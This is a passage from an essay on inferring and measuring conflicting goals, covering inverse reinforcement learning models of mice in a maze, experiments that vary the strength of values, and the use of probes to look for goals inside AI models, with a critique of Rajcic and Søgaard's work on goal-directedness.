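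*wW* + *hH* = ((*w* + *h*)/2)(*W* + *H*) + ((*w* - *h*)/2)(*W* - *H*)

The right-hand side describes the same rewards with two different maps. Suppose *W* is 1 at the port and 0 at home, and *H* is the reverse. Then *W* and *H* are opposed over port and home. But *W* + *H* has the same value at both places and *W* - *H* is higher at the port, so the new maps aren't opposed.

Requiring positive weights would exclude the second description, because the weight on *W* - *H* becomes negative once home outweighs water. But the model allows negative weights. In any case, a mouse that has just drunk may no longer be thirsty, and its wants would then have changed over time without conflicting at any moment.

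### Switching between goals

Some newer methods assume that animals switch between goals instead of blending them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that the earlier method needs similar trips and can't handle long recordings in which phases of behaviour vary in length. In their model, the animal is always in one of several hidden modes, each with its own reward function. The chance of switching depends on the current mode and the animal's location, and rewards can depend on where it has recently been. For example, a mouse that has drunk and stays near the port is likely to turn to another goal.

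*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the fixed window of recent places with a small neural network that summarises the whole trip so far. Its main assumptions are that each move serves one of a fixed number of reward functions, that the observer has a record of what accompanied each move, and that the network can use that record to estimate which reward function is active.

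They divided the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps, then repeatedly fitted the model to four fifths of them and used it to predict the rest. The predictions had an average log-likelihood of -0.65, against -0.73 for the method of Ke and colleagues. If these are natural logarithms per move, the model gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of about 52%, compared with 48% for the other method. They also tested the model on a simulated agent that gave up on a goal more readily the more often it met a barrier. The model tracked the agent's growing frustration, although it was not given the hidden counter that controlled it.

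Sheng and colleagues found three goals in the thirsty mice (water, home and exploration), whereas Ashwood and colleagues had found only water and home in the same group. The choice of data may explain much of the difference. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the animals spent 90% of their time in the maze exploring, and Ashwood and colleagues may have removed much of this exploration by selecting similar trips. The number of goals was also partly a judgement. Sheng and colleagues' predictions kept improving as they added goals, though only slightly beyond four, and they chose three partly to allow comparison with Ke and colleagues.

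A more basic problem for measuring conflict is that these switching models allow only one goal to drive each move. If a thirsty mouse heads home, the model can assign the move to the home goal, but it can't show whether the mouse still wanted water. Predicting the mouse's moves well doesn't show this either. On the labyrinth data, Sheng and colleagues compared their model with another switching model and with methods that use one fixed reward, but not with Ashwood and colleagues' model, which blends goals.

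*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) describes models that infer goals that switch or drift. Mice hunting crickets switched between a few objectives, while the rewards of mice learning a maze changed gradually. The models predicted held-out actions in both cases. They also generated long stretches of behaviour that resembled the animals' performance, which is a harder test than predicting one move at a time.

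### Changing the strength of a value

The two groups of mice suggest another kind of evidence. Depriving a mouse of water makes it thirstier, so an experimenter can vary one desire and see how the animal's behaviour changes. (The comparison in the maze isn't a clean test, because only the thirsty mice had a water port.) Goetz's second method does this inside an agent whose workings the observer knows:

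1. Decide which internal components represent which values.
2. List the actions the agent can take.
3. Raise and lower the strength of each value, at random or systematically.
4. Calculate how each value's strength correlates with each action.

He also mentioned tracing how much each component influences a recommended action as signals pass through the system. With either technique, two values conflict over an action if one makes it more likely and the other less likely.

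This can separate cases that look identical from outside. The table shows what happens when an observer makes one system 10% stronger in the earlier agent, which values *x* at a total of 2 and *y* at 0. We assume the agent chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule.

| Utilities of *x* in the two systems | Chance of picking *x* at first | First system 10% stronger | Second system 10% stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
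| 6 and -4 | 88% | 93% | 83% |
| 1 and 1 | 88% | 89% | 89% |

Before the change, no number of choices between *x* and *y* could distinguish the two agents. Afterwards, the opposed systems move the choice in opposite directions. The sizes of these shifts also show how strongly each system favours or disfavours *x*, something the choices alone gave no information about.

The method still measures only a preference's influence on action. Suppose Ruth longs for solitude, but something in her blocks every action that would satisfy the longing. Making it stronger would change nothing she does, so an observer would conclude that it doesn't exist. To find it, the observer would have to discover and remove the block. If removing the block would send Ruth home for the evening, it is less convincing to say that a desire with no effect on behaviour isn't a desire at all.

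### Looking for goals inside AI models

AI models suit Goetz's method better than people do, because an observer can change the numbers inside a model and run it again on the same question. The difficult first step is finding what plays the role of honesty in a language model, since no component is labelled "honesty". One tool is a *probe*, a small program trained to recognise a property of a model from its internal numbers. A probe that detects honesty doesn't show that honesty affects the model's choices, so the observer would still have to change what the probe found and see whether the choices changed.

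Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that an agent's goals can be determined objectively from either its behaviour or internal evidence. A measure by MacDermott and colleagues attributes a goal to an agent to the extent that pursuing the goal would predict its decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the result depends on how finely the observer describes goals. A mouse running towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. Ruth's list has the same problem, because her truthfulness could come from a concern for honesty or from a fear of being caught lying, and only the first would conflict with telling a kind lie that nobody could discover.

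Looking inside the agent raises other difficulties. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and one system can contain several mechanisms for it. With Goetz's method, weakening one mechanism might have little effect because another takes over, and the observer would then underestimate the value's strength. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the agent. A mouse could learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese.

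Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in a network, but the experiment only weakly supports such a general claim. They acknowledge that the kind of probe could explain the result, although they tried two kinds. The probes also used only the weights. Running a network on a few examples, or changing part of it and observing the output, might have easily identified its task.

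Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more broadly that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. This is at least partly true of a conflict rate, since whether to call a component "kindness" is a matter of interpretation, and a different list of components would give a different rate. But if strengthening one component makes a lie more likely and strengthening another makes it less likely, that opposition exists whatever the components are called. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

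They recommend studying agents in realistic simulations, where researchers can watch how behaviour develops under different constraints without first deciding what the agents' goals are. A simulation that only produced more choices wouldn't help someone count conflicts, because *g* would remain as uncertain as before. A simulation would help if it also changed the circumstances enough to shift the weights between the agent's preference systems, while keeping everything else the same.
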